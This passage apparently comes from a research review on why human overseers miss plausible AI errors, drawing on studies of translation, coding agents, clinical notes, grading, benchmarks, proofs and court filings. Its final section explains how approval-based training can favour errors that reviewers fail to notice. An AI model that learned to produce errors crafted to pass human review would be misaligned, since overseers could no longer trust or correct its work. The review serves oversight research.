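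### Fluency or humanlike errors

Yamada's explanation is that the errors resemble the ones people make. Scourneau and De Faria Pires focus on the fluent writing around the errors. Both the errors and the writing around them changed as translation systems improved, so comparing an old system with a new one can't show which matters.

Yamada's evidence that the neural system's errors were humanlike is also fairly weak. It compares broad categories, and "distorted meaning" can cover both a subtle misreading and complete nonsense. Translating "credited" as "became a member", in a sentence about Jobs and *Toy Story*, belongs to the category that contained most of the students' own errors, but few people would make that mistake.

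The errors that Sarti and colleagues planted come closer to separating the two explanations, because they all appeared in drafts from the same system. Without highlights, all six professionals removed a piece of added text, and five of the six fixed a title that was too literal. But they corrected wrong acronyms only once in 24 chances, and only one of the six noticed that two numbers were swapped. A sentence with a wrong acronym reads just as smoothly, so an editor has to check it against the original to find the error.

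That fits the idea that people miss plausible errors, humanlike or not, though four of the six corrected a different wrong number. Humanlikeness could also have played a part, because people very often mix up letters or digits too.

In *Source or target first?* (2022), Volkart, Girletti and colleagues found that translation students corrected about half of the machine's errors on average, whether they read the original or the translation first. Left to themselves, the students tended to neglect the original. Reading it may not be enough to catch errors that are invisible in the translation alone, unless the editor also compares the details and understands them.

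Researchers could separate the two explanations by planting the same errors in a fluent draft and a stilted one. The set would include errors that human translators often make and errors that they almost never make, all of which translators could find only by checking the original. If fluency makes errors harder to notice, translators should miss more of both kinds in the fluent draft. If humanlikeness does, they should miss more of the common human errors than the rare ones in both drafts.

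## People checking AI code, clinical messages and grades

A translator has to compare a draft with the original text, but a programmer can run code to see what it does. This should make errors easier to find, as long as the programmer thinks of a test that would expose them. Researchers have also studied people who check web research, medical documents and school grades. Some of these reviewers accepted an error even with clear evidence of it in front of them.

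### Silent and visible defects in code

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to build six small features with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code by itself. The agent's code was correct for two features. For two others, it had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but still passed the automatic checks that participants had to run before handing it over. For the last two, it failed those checks, and a comment pointed out the problem.

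The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). They couldn't move on until the code passed the checks, so they had to deal with the visible failures.

One feature added up each member's charges, refunds and cancellations. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and nine of the 12 people who got this defect fixed it. Another feature merged overlapping class times in the same room. The agent had written "less than or equal to" instead of "less than", so the code merged a class that ended at ten with one that started at ten. Only one of 12 people fixed this defect.

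A competent programmer might easily make either mistake. The other four silent defects were similarly ordinary. One, for example, kept the first reading from a machine when the task called for the latest. But the share of people who fixed each defect ranged from 8% to 75%, so something other than how humanlike the defects were must explain much of the variation.

Skill seems to partly explain how many silent defects programmers fixed. Beginners fixed 17% of theirs, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

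### Where the checking broke down

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than the required checks. The table shows what went wrong in the 43 tasks where the defect remained in the code.

| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Checked only in general terms | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the relevant one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
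| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

General checks included rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to "check" its work. These would not necessarily expose the refund defect, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge, though that is a sensible test. To find the defect, a participant had to spot the mistake in the code or enter a charge and an equal refund for the same member, which should leave a total of zero.

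In four of the 43 tasks, participants recognised the defect but did not fix it, so the share they fixed is slightly lower than the share they noticed, which was about 45%. Some may also have decided in advance not to check carefully. One told the researchers that the tasks "felt low stakes" and that they would check more if the task were serious. Deciding to check less is different from forgiving an error, but being better at spotting errors wouldn't fix it either.

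Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time presumably went into the repair, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes of checking would have been enough.

### After a visible failure

Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One recalled an AI citing an article that didn't exist, which "snapped me out of it" and led them to check more carefully. If this reaction is common, strange errors like this one could make people better at finding humanlike ones.

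The experiment suggests that any such benefit fades quickly. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks (50%) when it came straight after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

But the second group had only six people, and three more fixes would have raised their rate to 36%. Overall, participants fixed about the same share of silent defects before a visible failure as after one. The researchers call the result suggestive.

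Telling people how they had done may have helped more. After three tasks, participants saw the results of their work, including defects that the automatic checks had missed. They had fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round, and this rose to 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they chose better tests and interpreted the results better. Practice may account for some of the improvement. One participant also began to suspect "a trap in the questions", which is useful in an experiment, but people may not have that suspicion in ordinary work.

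### Agents whose work looks reasonable

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an AI agent that uses a web browser and records its steps with screenshots. The errors were the agent's own rather than planted by the researchers. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

In the first study, participants gave the agent several tasks, including working out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

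The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work: a flowchart of its steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants correctly judged 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the list. Each type of summary covered different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

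People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did". Another said they could double-check if the agent took a different path from the one they would have taken. These participants used their own way of working to judge where errors might be, which would make them more likely to miss an error, even a strange one, inside a familiar process. The researchers didn't measure whether people caught more errors when the process was unfamiliar.

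For the third study, the researchers combined the list with highlighted evidence and links to the agent's full record. New participants judged four answers with this interface and four with a version of the ordinary one, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the new interface and 73% with the ordinary one, but the researchers did not consider this a meaningful improvement.

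The published averages imply that participants approved 11 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. The whole improvement came from two correct answers that participants had rejected with the ordinary interface. The new interface helped them recognise wrong answers faster, in 230 seconds on average compared with 271. But they were also more confident when they approved a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the ordinary one.

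One possible reason is that the new interface showed a green tick beside each requirement that the agent classified as met, even when the classification was wrong. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the difference between the interfaces.

### Confidence as a warning sign

Participants in the coding experiment were usually confident when they missed an error. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where a silent defect survived (79%), so a second review of every task rated 3 or below would have caught at most nine of the 43. After participants saw their first-round results, their average confidence on tasks with silent defects fell only from 4.17 to 4.09.

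*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) found a similar problem among 86 Python programmers. An assertion is a line of code that states what should be true at a certain point in a program. The programmers judged correct assertions with 74% accuracy and incorrect ones with 49%, but were about equally confident in both cases. Explanations in ordinary language did not help overall.

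Assuming each judgement was a simple choice between right and wrong, these programmers flagged 49% of the incorrect assertions and 26% of the correct ones. Their sensitivity was therefore about 0.6, compared with about 1.5 for the two reviewers in the earlier signal detection example. Making them more suspicious would mostly have led them to reject more correct assertions as well.

People's confidence probably reflects the checks they have done. Someone who has run three tests and seen them all pass has good reason to feel confident about what those tests covered, but may never think of a fourth test that would reveal an error. So a kind of error they haven't thought of would not lower their confidence.

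Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better guide to whether they had missed a defect. Sixteen people in the coding experiment fixed one silent defect and missed the other. They rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher, out of 5, on the task where they fixed the defect. These ratings are useful only when compared with the same person's usual rating, because people who generally rated themselves higher weren't more thorough than others. Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded eye movements and heart rate, but neither reliably showed when someone was missing a defect.

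### Clinical messages and notes

AI increasingly drafts doctors' consultation notes and replies to patients. Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in drafted replies and asked primary care physicians to review them. According to Medical Economics, a trade publication, most of the physicians missed critical mistakes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the physicians caught omissions at roughly the same rate as objective errors.

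This is a little surprising, because a reviewer can't see a missing sentence. *For the record* (2026), a review of research on software that drafts clinical notes from speech, suggests that omissions may be particularly hard to spot for this reason. The translation students who overlooked a missing "European" had the same difficulty. But a doctor who knows what a good reply to a patient should contain may notice a gap without comparing the draft with anything, something an editor of a newspaper translation can rarely do.

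Leaving something out is a humanlike error, at least as a broad category. Fox and colleagues compared 98 notes written by clinicians, taken from two public collections, with transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and in the collection that supplied 53 of the notes, missing facts made up 56% of all discrepancies. Omissions also made up 54% to 86% of the errors in AI-drafted notes in three published audits. Objective errors could be humanlike, such as writing the wrong dose, or strange, such as prescribing a medicine for the patient's dog.

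Fox and colleagues also describe a strange error that is easy to overlook. In an audit of three commercial systems that draft clinical notes, two recorded a physical examination in notes of telephone consultations. They had rewritten the patient's history as if the doctor had examined the patient. A doctor would be very unlikely to make this mistake after a phone call, unless a template had filled in the findings. But a line saying the patient's chest was clear looks normal in a clinical note, so a busy doctor may not notice that nobody could have listened to the chest over the phone.

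Reviewers might miss this kind of error because they have never seen a colleague make it. But the audit counted errors in the notes and didn't test whether the doctors who sign such notes would notice the errors.

Human review can remove many errors under other conditions. *For the record* cites research in which review reduced clinically significant errors in notes drafted by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition often substitutes a similar-sounding word, which may leave a sentence that makes little sense. If so, many of those errors were probably easier to notice than a missing symptom or an examination that never happened.

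### Teachers and wrong grades

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a piece of student work with a score of 5 out of 10 and then gave their own grade. A checklist showed whether each of the student's five answers was right or wrong. For some teachers four answers were right, so the work deserved 8, and for others only one was right, so it deserved 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the score of 5 and others that an AI system had.

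When the score was too low, teachers' own grades were off by an average of 1.38 points if they thought a colleague had given the score and 1.58 points if they thought an AI had. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased the error by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the score was too high, the average errors were 1.93 points for the colleague and 1.81 for the AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

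Every original score was off by three points, so teachers left much of the error uncorrected even when they thought a colleague had made it. This remaining error matters more for the student than the extra 0.30 points from the AI label.

Despite the paper's title, the experiment provides little evidence about whether experts fail to notice errors. The researchers designed the checklist to make the right score easy to work out, so that they could isolate teachers' reluctance to overrule the AI. Some teachers may have ignored the checklist, but most of the effect probably reflects how teachers responded to errors that were easy to see.

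This doesn't necessarily contradict the experiments in which people gave up on a machine more quickly than on a person after the same mistake, because most of those people knew there had been a mistake. Nobody told the Greek teachers that the low score was wrong. They may have thought that the AI was applying a tougher standard, and that it wasn't their place to soften it.

Goulas and colleagues offer a related explanation, that harshness makes an AI grader seem more competent. In their analysis, perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the effect of the AI label on harsh scores. But teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both the harsh and the lenient condition, so it is hard to see how a higher opinion of the AI could have made them defer to it. They also gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so they may have been justifying their choice. An overseer's low opinion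 of AI doesn't guarantee strict oversight of it. In *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026), Megalokonomou says of the teachers that "distrust didn't make them more vigilant".

### Which errors the studies compared

The table classifies the errors mainly by the content of the wrong answer. None of these studies reports how often competent people make the same error on the same item, which the other definition of "humanlike" requires.

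| Study | Errors | Humanlike or strange? | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues, silent defects | Ignoring refunds, merging back-to-back classes | Humanlike and plausible | Whether a failed check exposed the defect |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, visible failures | Returning nothing, or an empty list | Mixed | The same |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | The agent's own errors, such as a guessed ticket price | Mostly humanlike | How the interface presented the agent's work |
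| Kaufman and Murali | Incorrect assertions | Unclear | Quality of the assertions, and explanations |
| Biro and colleagues | Omissions and objective errors | Omissions humanlike, the rest unclear | Type of error |
| Goulas and colleagues | A score three points too low or too high | Humanlike | Who gave the score, and the direction of the error |

The visible failures in the coding experiment are hard to classify as humanlike or strange. Forgetting a return statement, which makes a Python function return nothing, is a common beginner's mistake. But it would be much stranger for a competent programmer to hand over a billing function that produces an empty bill for every customer. Either way, participants noticed these failures because a check failed and a comment gave the reason, and they would probably have noticed even the most humanlike defect under the same conditions.

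The teachers' task is also a mixed case. Before the experiment, educators and other specialists helped design realistic mistakes, and the researchers confirmed that ChatGPT made similar ones. But a teacher whose checklist shows four of five answers marked right should rarely give a score of 5 out of 10, so the error may be strange given the marks for each item, even though the score alone looks ordinary.

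None of these studies compares humanlike errors with strange ones that are equally visible. The coding experiment mainly shows that people deal with errors when something draws attention to them and often miss them when nothing does. This fits the prediction that overseers often miss humanlike errors, but the result would be the same if resemblance to human error made no difference.

The studies also don't show that reviewers miss AI errors because human colleagues don't make that kind of error. The closest evidence comes from the third study of Magentic-UI, where participants often checked the arithmetic, or whether the screenshots matched the text, and missed an error elsewhere. They had some idea of where mistakes were likely, which they may have learned from colleagues' work, but they may also have checked whatever was easiest.

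### An experiment that would separate them

Researchers could run a fairer test using notes of telephone consultations. They would first ask several hundred doctors to write notes from recorded calls without AI. An AI error would count as humanlike if, say, at least one in 20 doctors made the same error on the same call. It would count as strange if no doctor made it and a separate panel thought that no reasonable colleague would make it.

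They would then make pairs of notes that differ in one sentence. One note might give the wrong strength for a tablet, while the other might wrongly record that the doctor listened to the patient's chest. The two sentences would be equally well written and appear in the same part of the note, and doctors would have rated the two errors as about equally harmful.

Matching the errors for visibility is the difficult part. Researchers can't match them by how often reviewers normally find them, because that is the result they want to measure. They could instead show another group of doctors each sentence next to the relevant part of the transcript and ask whether it is correct. If 95% of these doctors recognise each error within ten seconds, the errors are equally visible for this purpose. Any difference in how often reviewers find them in a whole note must then come from where reviewers look and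 how suspicious they are of what they read there.

The main group of reviewers would check complete notes and mark any errors, then answer questions about the system. Most of the notes would be correct so that the researchers could count false alarms. After the questions, the researchers would show reviewers every error, including the ones they had missed, and ask how much work they would give the system next. The researchers could then measure how much each kind of error reduced that amount.

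The researchers could test whether reviewers rely on what they know from colleagues by giving some of them a short list of mistakes that doctors often make and others a list of mistakes typical of the AI. The second list might warn, without mentioning examinations, that the AI sometimes records things that couldn't have happened in a phone call. If reviewers overlook strange errors because they don't think to look for them, the second list should help them find many more. If it makes little difference, inexperience with the AI's mistakes is probably not the main problem.

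The experiment would need to be much larger than the ones described here. Researchers would need about 170 judgements of each kind of error to have a good chance of distinguishing a detection rate of 50% from one of 35%, and more if each reviewer makes several judgements. They would also need dozens of pairs, because detection in the coding experiment varied so much between six ordinary defects that an unlucky choice of two or three could have made almost any category of error look hard to find.

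## How humanlike AI errors now are

How much overseers' uneven judgement matters depends on how many humanlike and how many strange errors AI systems make. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the best models rarely fail questions most people can answer, and their wrong answers can closely resemble people's. But models and people still tend to fail on different questions.

### Measuring shared mistakes

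Two students can both score 90% on a test and get entirely different questions wrong. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) proposed a measure called error consistency, which shows how far two answerers' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracies predict. (Their paper is also called *Beyond Accuracy* but is unrelated to the 2026 one.) Two answerers agree on a question, in this sense, if both get it right or both get it wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, then

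expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

error consistency κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

A κ of 0 means the two being compared share no more errors than chance would produce, and a κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same questions.

Suppose a person gets 80 of 100 questions right and a model gets 90. By chance, they would both be right on 72 questions and both wrong on two, so their expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If they are actually both wrong on six questions, they are both right on 76 and agree on 82. Error consistency is then (0.82 − 0.74) ÷ (1 − 0.74), or about 0.31.

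Even if all ten of the model's errors were on questions the person also got wrong, κ would only reach 0.62, because the person got ten other questions wrong that the model got right. A low score can therefore partly reflect a difference in accuracy. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) argues that this helps explain the low scores earlier researchers found when comparing people with image-recognition networks.

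Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 such networks. People agreed with each other well above chance about which pictures were hard. But the error consistency between people and networks was close to zero for line drawings and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. *LAION-C* (2025) reported values of 0.15 to 0.45 for newer image models.

Error consistency measures how humanlike a model's errors are by whether the model and people get the same items wrong, regardless of what wrong answers they give. If a person mistakes a cat for a dog and a model mistakes the same cat for a bicycle, that counts as a shared error.

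### Larger models and easy questions

In *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found that questions people find easy were generally easier for language models too, so the models' failures partly tracked what people find difficult. But even the larger models, which had more training to follow instructions, made some errors at every level of difficulty, and people missed some of those errors even on the easiest questions.

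According to a summary of the research, *Scaled-up Instructable Model Become Less Reliable*, early models often avoided questions, while later ones much more often gave wrong answers that seemed sensible. People checking the answers frequently missed errors on difficult questions. A model that replaces refusals with plausible errors is harder to oversee, even if it also gets more answers right, because nobody can mistake a refusal for a correct answer. In a press release on AlphaGalileo, Schellaert concluded that "user supervision to correct errors is not the solution".

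Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures from models released in 2024, such as OpenAI's o1-preview, but they call these examples anecdotal. All of those models are now well behind the best ones.

### Humanity's First Exam

In a much more recent test, *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) looked for strange errors directly. They wrote questions that need no expertise, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least one of several leading models had failed it and the failure would seem absurd. They then wrote close variants of each question, and dropped a set if fewer than three of four people could answer its original question. This left 544 questions in 136 sets of four.

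Eighteen models answered every question six times. The table shows how often some of them were right on a single try, and how often they would answer all four questions in a set four times each without an error.

| Model | Right on a single try | Whole set right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.4% | 73.7% |
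| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 85.7% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but got only 86% of whole sets right on average. Strange errors seem to be getting rarer, since the newer version of Claude Fable did better than the older one. Both versions came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so the improvement isn't due to the questions having been chosen to defeat the older version.

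A single check can easily miss the errors that remain. When one of the 12 best models got any question in a set of four wrong, it usually got only one wrong, so an overseer who tried one question at random would probably see a correct answer. Asking the same question again may not help either. GPT-6.2 Astra's scores imply that it got nearly every question right every time or wrong every time.

The lower figure for whole sets doesn't show that models are less reliable than people, because Kelly and colleagues didn't test people on the variants. People answered 91% of the original questions correctly, working without calculators or other tools. If their errors were random, people with that accuracy would get all four questions in a set right only 68% of the time, even with one try at each.

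Models and people found different things hard. Across 19 types of question, the correlation between their accuracy rates was −0.64. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging which way an arrow points. People did best on the visual questions and worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. An overseer who checks the reasoning in an AI's report but trusts its reading of a chart would be checking the part less likely to be wrong.

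The researchers chose these questions to make models fail, so the correlation could be quite different for the questions people normally ask. On some visual tasks, however, strange errors were recently close to universal. *An Exam for Active Observers*, published in July 2026, gave three people and six leading models 85 questions, some of which involved counting the separate regions in a picture. The people averaged 96%, while the best model, GPT-5.5, got 11%.

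Many of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam would not look strange. About 40% were off by one or had a single wrong element. Like the strawberry count, these errors are strange by item but humanlike by answer. If a model says there are five mugs when there are four, an overseer who hasn't counted them has no reason to doubt it. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a riddle without noticing a change, or accepted a false premise. People sometimes made such mistakes too. When the researchers asked about an event that never happened, three of four people named a real treaty.

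These shares are approximate, because Kelly and colleagues used an AI model to classify the errors. A second model put near misses at 32%.

### Similar answers, different questions

LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, compared errors by item and by answer. They used puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In one puzzle, every shape should turn blue except the odd one out, which should turn red. The most common human error was to turn the rightmost shape red, following a rule that fits the first two examples but not the third.

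The researchers had an AI system write short programs that reproduced the wrong answers of people and of four model set-ups (one language model run at three levels of effort, and a second model). They trained classifiers to tell from the programs whether a person or a model had made each error. Two of the set-ups were more accurate than people (81% and 72%, compared with 60%). For these two, a classifier shown one human error and one model error on the same puzzle could tell which was which only about 60% of the time, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. For the two less accurate set-ups, it was right roughly 70% to 75% of the time.

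The more accurate models gave wrong answers that looked much like people's, but they failed on different puzzles. The correlation between people's success rates and each model's was only 0.30 to 0.34. If this holds more widely, an overseer will often find familiar-looking errors on problems that a person would have got right.

This result is tentative. The programs reproduced only about half of the wrong answers, and the oddest errors may be among those they did not reproduce. The classifiers also used fairly crude features of the programs, and both models were open-weight and less capable than the best commercial models.

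Vision research also suggests that accuracy and humanlikeness are separate. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) had 45 models identify objects from their silhouettes. Thirty-four were more accurate than the human observers, but only four of those matched the error consistency that people had with each other. The other 30 typically reached about 78% of that level, so they still shared many of people's difficulties.

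Whether an AI error counts as humanlike also depends on the conditions under which people answer. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, asked 153 people questions about pictures. Each person saw some pictures for 80 milliseconds and others for as long as they liked. Models that process the picture and the question separately tended to fail on the questions that people missed after only a glimpse. Models that process the two together, as chatbots do, tended on average to fail on the questions that people missed even with unlimited viewing time. Researchers who classify errors as humanlike should therefore say how much time and information the people had.

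In language tasks, humanlike errors may be a passing stage. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) found that models' comprehension errors were most like people's when the models were neither too weak nor too strong. Weak models also misunderstand simple sentences that people understand, while strong models understand many of the complicated sentences that confuse people.

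AI errors can also resemble human errors overall but differ in detail. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026), people who recalled one digit of a sequence wrongly got the next one wrong 71% of the time. For models whose overall memory limits had been made more humanlike, the rate was 56% with one method and 94% with another.

### Errors in code and prose

For code, the available comparisons are too broad to settle how humanlike AI errors are. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) examined changes that five coding agents and human programmers submitted to real software projects. The agents differed more from each other than from people on several measures of quality and later maintenance. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that researchers most often report functional bugs, where the code does the wrong thing, and stability bugs. The research it reviews attributes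 a substantial share of these to hallucination.

Neither result shows whether a competent programmer would have made the same mistake on the same task. Code that ignores refunds and code that calls a function that doesn't exist could both count as functional bugs, but only the first is a typical human oversight.

There is even less evidence on prose. One of the few direct comparisons is Fox and colleagues' review of clinical notes, in which both doctors and AI systems most often erred by leaving something out. Although they share this type of error, they may leave out different facts.

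### Proofs that look right

Mathematicians have given some of the clearest descriptions of AI errors that are both plausible and strange. Klowden and Tao (2026) write in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* that an AI's argument can look flawless but rest on a basic mistake, such as the claim that all odd numbers are prime. A human mathematician would have unlearned this mistake early in training.

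Experts can miss a mistake in an AI-written proof. Experienced mathematicians judge a proof partly by its "smell", an impression they form before checking each step. This works fairly well on human proofs, because people with poor mathematical intuition usually make superficial mistakes too. But developers train AI models to produce text that resembles correct proofs, so how an AI proof reads is no longer a good guide to the reasoning underneath.

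Similar problems came up in First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on research problems whose solutions they haven't yet published. After the first round, in early 2026, Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* described AI solutions with a crucial mistake buried deep in a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, said it was tempting to conclude that no human who understood the words "would make this mistake". The Harvard Mathematics Department said some of the solutions were nearly impossible to vet.

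*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a second round of testing, for which the organisers recruited about 30 specialists to referee 39 solutions from four AI systems. At least one system produced an acceptable solution to seven of the ten problems. The organisers report that AI solutions tended to set out the routine parts in meticulous detail and gloss over the hardest steps. Some cited papers that didn't contain the results they needed.

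Some of these errors are humanlike. Students also write "by standard arguments" when they are stuck, and a referee who concentrates on the hard steps, as with a human proof, will look in the right place. But the same referee could easily miss a false statement in a routine calculation. *The AI Research Assistant* (2026) gives another fairly humanlike example, in which an AI assumed that a function's second derivative never changed sign and then treated it as a constant. The researcher found the error only by checking the argument in detail.

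Knowing that an AI wrote a proof can also change how carefully people read it. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who feels "far less motivated to read the paper properly" when its author was aiming for plausibility and did not believe the argument. This loss of motivation comes before anyone has found an error, and it could make errors more likely to go unnoticed.

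Mathematicians tend to remember and retell the most striking mistakes, so their accounts can't show how common such mistakes are. *IMProofBench* (2025) counted errors in AI proofs and found logical errors in 42% of Claude Opus 4.6's answers, but did not compare them with errors in human proofs.

The accounts also predate some of the field's biggest results. By November 2026, AI systems had helped produce computer-checked proofs on famous problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. A computer check would expose a false step in a calculation even if the text around it reads well. But mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem they wanted to solve.

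### Invented cases in court filings

Lawyers are supposed to check the AI-drafted documents they file, but many have missed citations to cases that don't exist. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-generated falsehoods, mostly fake citations. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025. By 10 October 2026 the total had tripled to 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the vendor Vaquill.

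Like an invented journal reference, an invented court case looks right because its citation follows the standard format. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* distinguishes cases that don't exist from citations whose reference leads to a real case with a different name. The second kind is harder to catch, because a lawyer who checked only that the reference existed would accept it.

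Specialised legal research tools still hallucinate, even when they look up real documents before answering. Magesh and colleagues found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of cases when they tested such tools, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The library also describes a new rule in one US state that requires verification that the authorities cited in filings "exist and are accurately cited". The rule specifies what to check, which should help if lawyers miss these errors because they don't think to look for them.

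Citizen Digital's *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs* quotes Judge Linda Kevins of New York, who warned that invented cases waste the time and money of the court and the other side, and could harm the reputation of judges falsely named as writing the decisions. Charlotin says in the same article that once a court finds an invented case, the lawyer's credibility is "in tatters".

But the penalties vary a lot. Charlotin lists two people who represented themselves in US federal courts and received only warnings on 30 October 2025, although one had cited five fabricated cases. Some lawyers still win after citing invented cases, because they are right about the rest of the law. The judges punished those lawyers' errors but did not treat them as proof that the whole argument was wrong.

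These punishments are also for the overseer, not the AI. A judge may be angry that a lawyer signed a document without checking it, and might react much the same way if a careless human assistant had invented the case. To show that an error's strangeness makes judges harsher, researchers would have to compare these decisions with decisions about equally harmful human errors, such as relying on a real case that a higher court has overturned.

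The database also cannot show how often lawyers miss invented citations. It includes only cases in which a court discussed the problem, so it leaves out errors that lawyers corrected before filing and errors that nobody noticed. Calculating an error rate from the 2,184 cases would also require knowing how many filings used AI. The rapid growth in cases could mean that more lawyers use AI, that judges and opponents check more citations, or both.

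The database probably also overstates how much of the problem consists of invented cases. A quick search can show that a case doesn't exist, while exposing a subtle misreading of a real case requires reading the decision and arguing about what it means. Lawyers have always misread cases, so a court that finds a misreading may have no reason to suspect that an AI was involved.

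## What models learn from overseers who miss plausible errors

When developers train a model to win human approval, they discourage an error only if overseers notice it and mark the answer down. The pressure that training puts on a kind of error is therefore roughly

pressure = chance that overseers notice the error × penalty once they notice it

Training on overseers' judgments does not penalize an error that overseers always miss, however much harm it does. If overseers notice glaring strange errors more often than plausible ones, training should remove the strange errors faster, and overseers will miss a larger share of the errors that remain.

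### Fewer errors that are harder to catch

Suppose 10% of a model's outputs contain a glaring strange error and another 10% contain a plausible one. Overseers notice 80% of the strange errors and 30% of the plausible ones. Training then cuts strange errors to 2% of outputs and plausible ones to 8%. The last column of the table shows a worse outcome, in which every strange error that training removes becomes a plausible error instead of a correct answer. Except in the last row, the figures are shares of all outputs.

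| | Before training | After training | After training, if strange errors turn into plausible ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strange errors | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Plausible errors | 10% | 8% | 16% |
| All errors | 20% | 10% | 18% |
| Errors that overseers notice | 11% | 4% | 6.4% |
| Errors that overseers miss | 9% | 6% | 11.6% |
| Missed errors as a share of all errors | 45% | 60% | 64% |

In the middle column, the model has clearly improved. It makes half as many errors, and fewer of them get past the overseers. But overseers who count only the errors they notice will think errors have fallen by almost two-thirds, and they are now a weaker safeguard because they catch a smaller share of the errors. In the last column, the errors they notice fall by about 40%, which would also look like progress in their records, even though they miss more errors than before.

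Training can favour errors that look right even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone and nothing in it represents the people who check its work. Similarly, farmers who weed rice fields by hand pull up the plants that stand out, and over many generations some barnyard grass has come to look like rice.

The comparisons in RLHF can widen the gap. Suppose raters notice 80% of strange errors and 30% of plausible ones. When they compare a correct answer with one that contains an error, they pick the correct one if they notice the error and otherwise pick at random. The correct answer will then win 90% of the time against a strange error and 65% of the time against a plausible one. Under the usual formula for reward models, those win rates correspond to reward differences of about 2.2 and 0.6. The penalty for a strange error is therefore about three and a half times as large, although raters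 notice strange errors only 2.7 times as often.

Raters who miss an error may not pick at random, though. If the wrong answer is better written, they might prefer it 80% of the time. The correct answer would then win only 44% of comparisons against a plausible error, so the reward model would score the wrong answer higher and training would encourage it.

A rater's harsh reaction to strange errors matters when both answers in a comparison are wrong, as they often are on hard questions. A rater who finds an absurd error more off-putting than an equally harmful slip will choose the answer with the slip, and the model will learn to prefer such slips. The reaction makes no difference when one answer is right, because the rater can only choose an answer, not record how bad the other one is.

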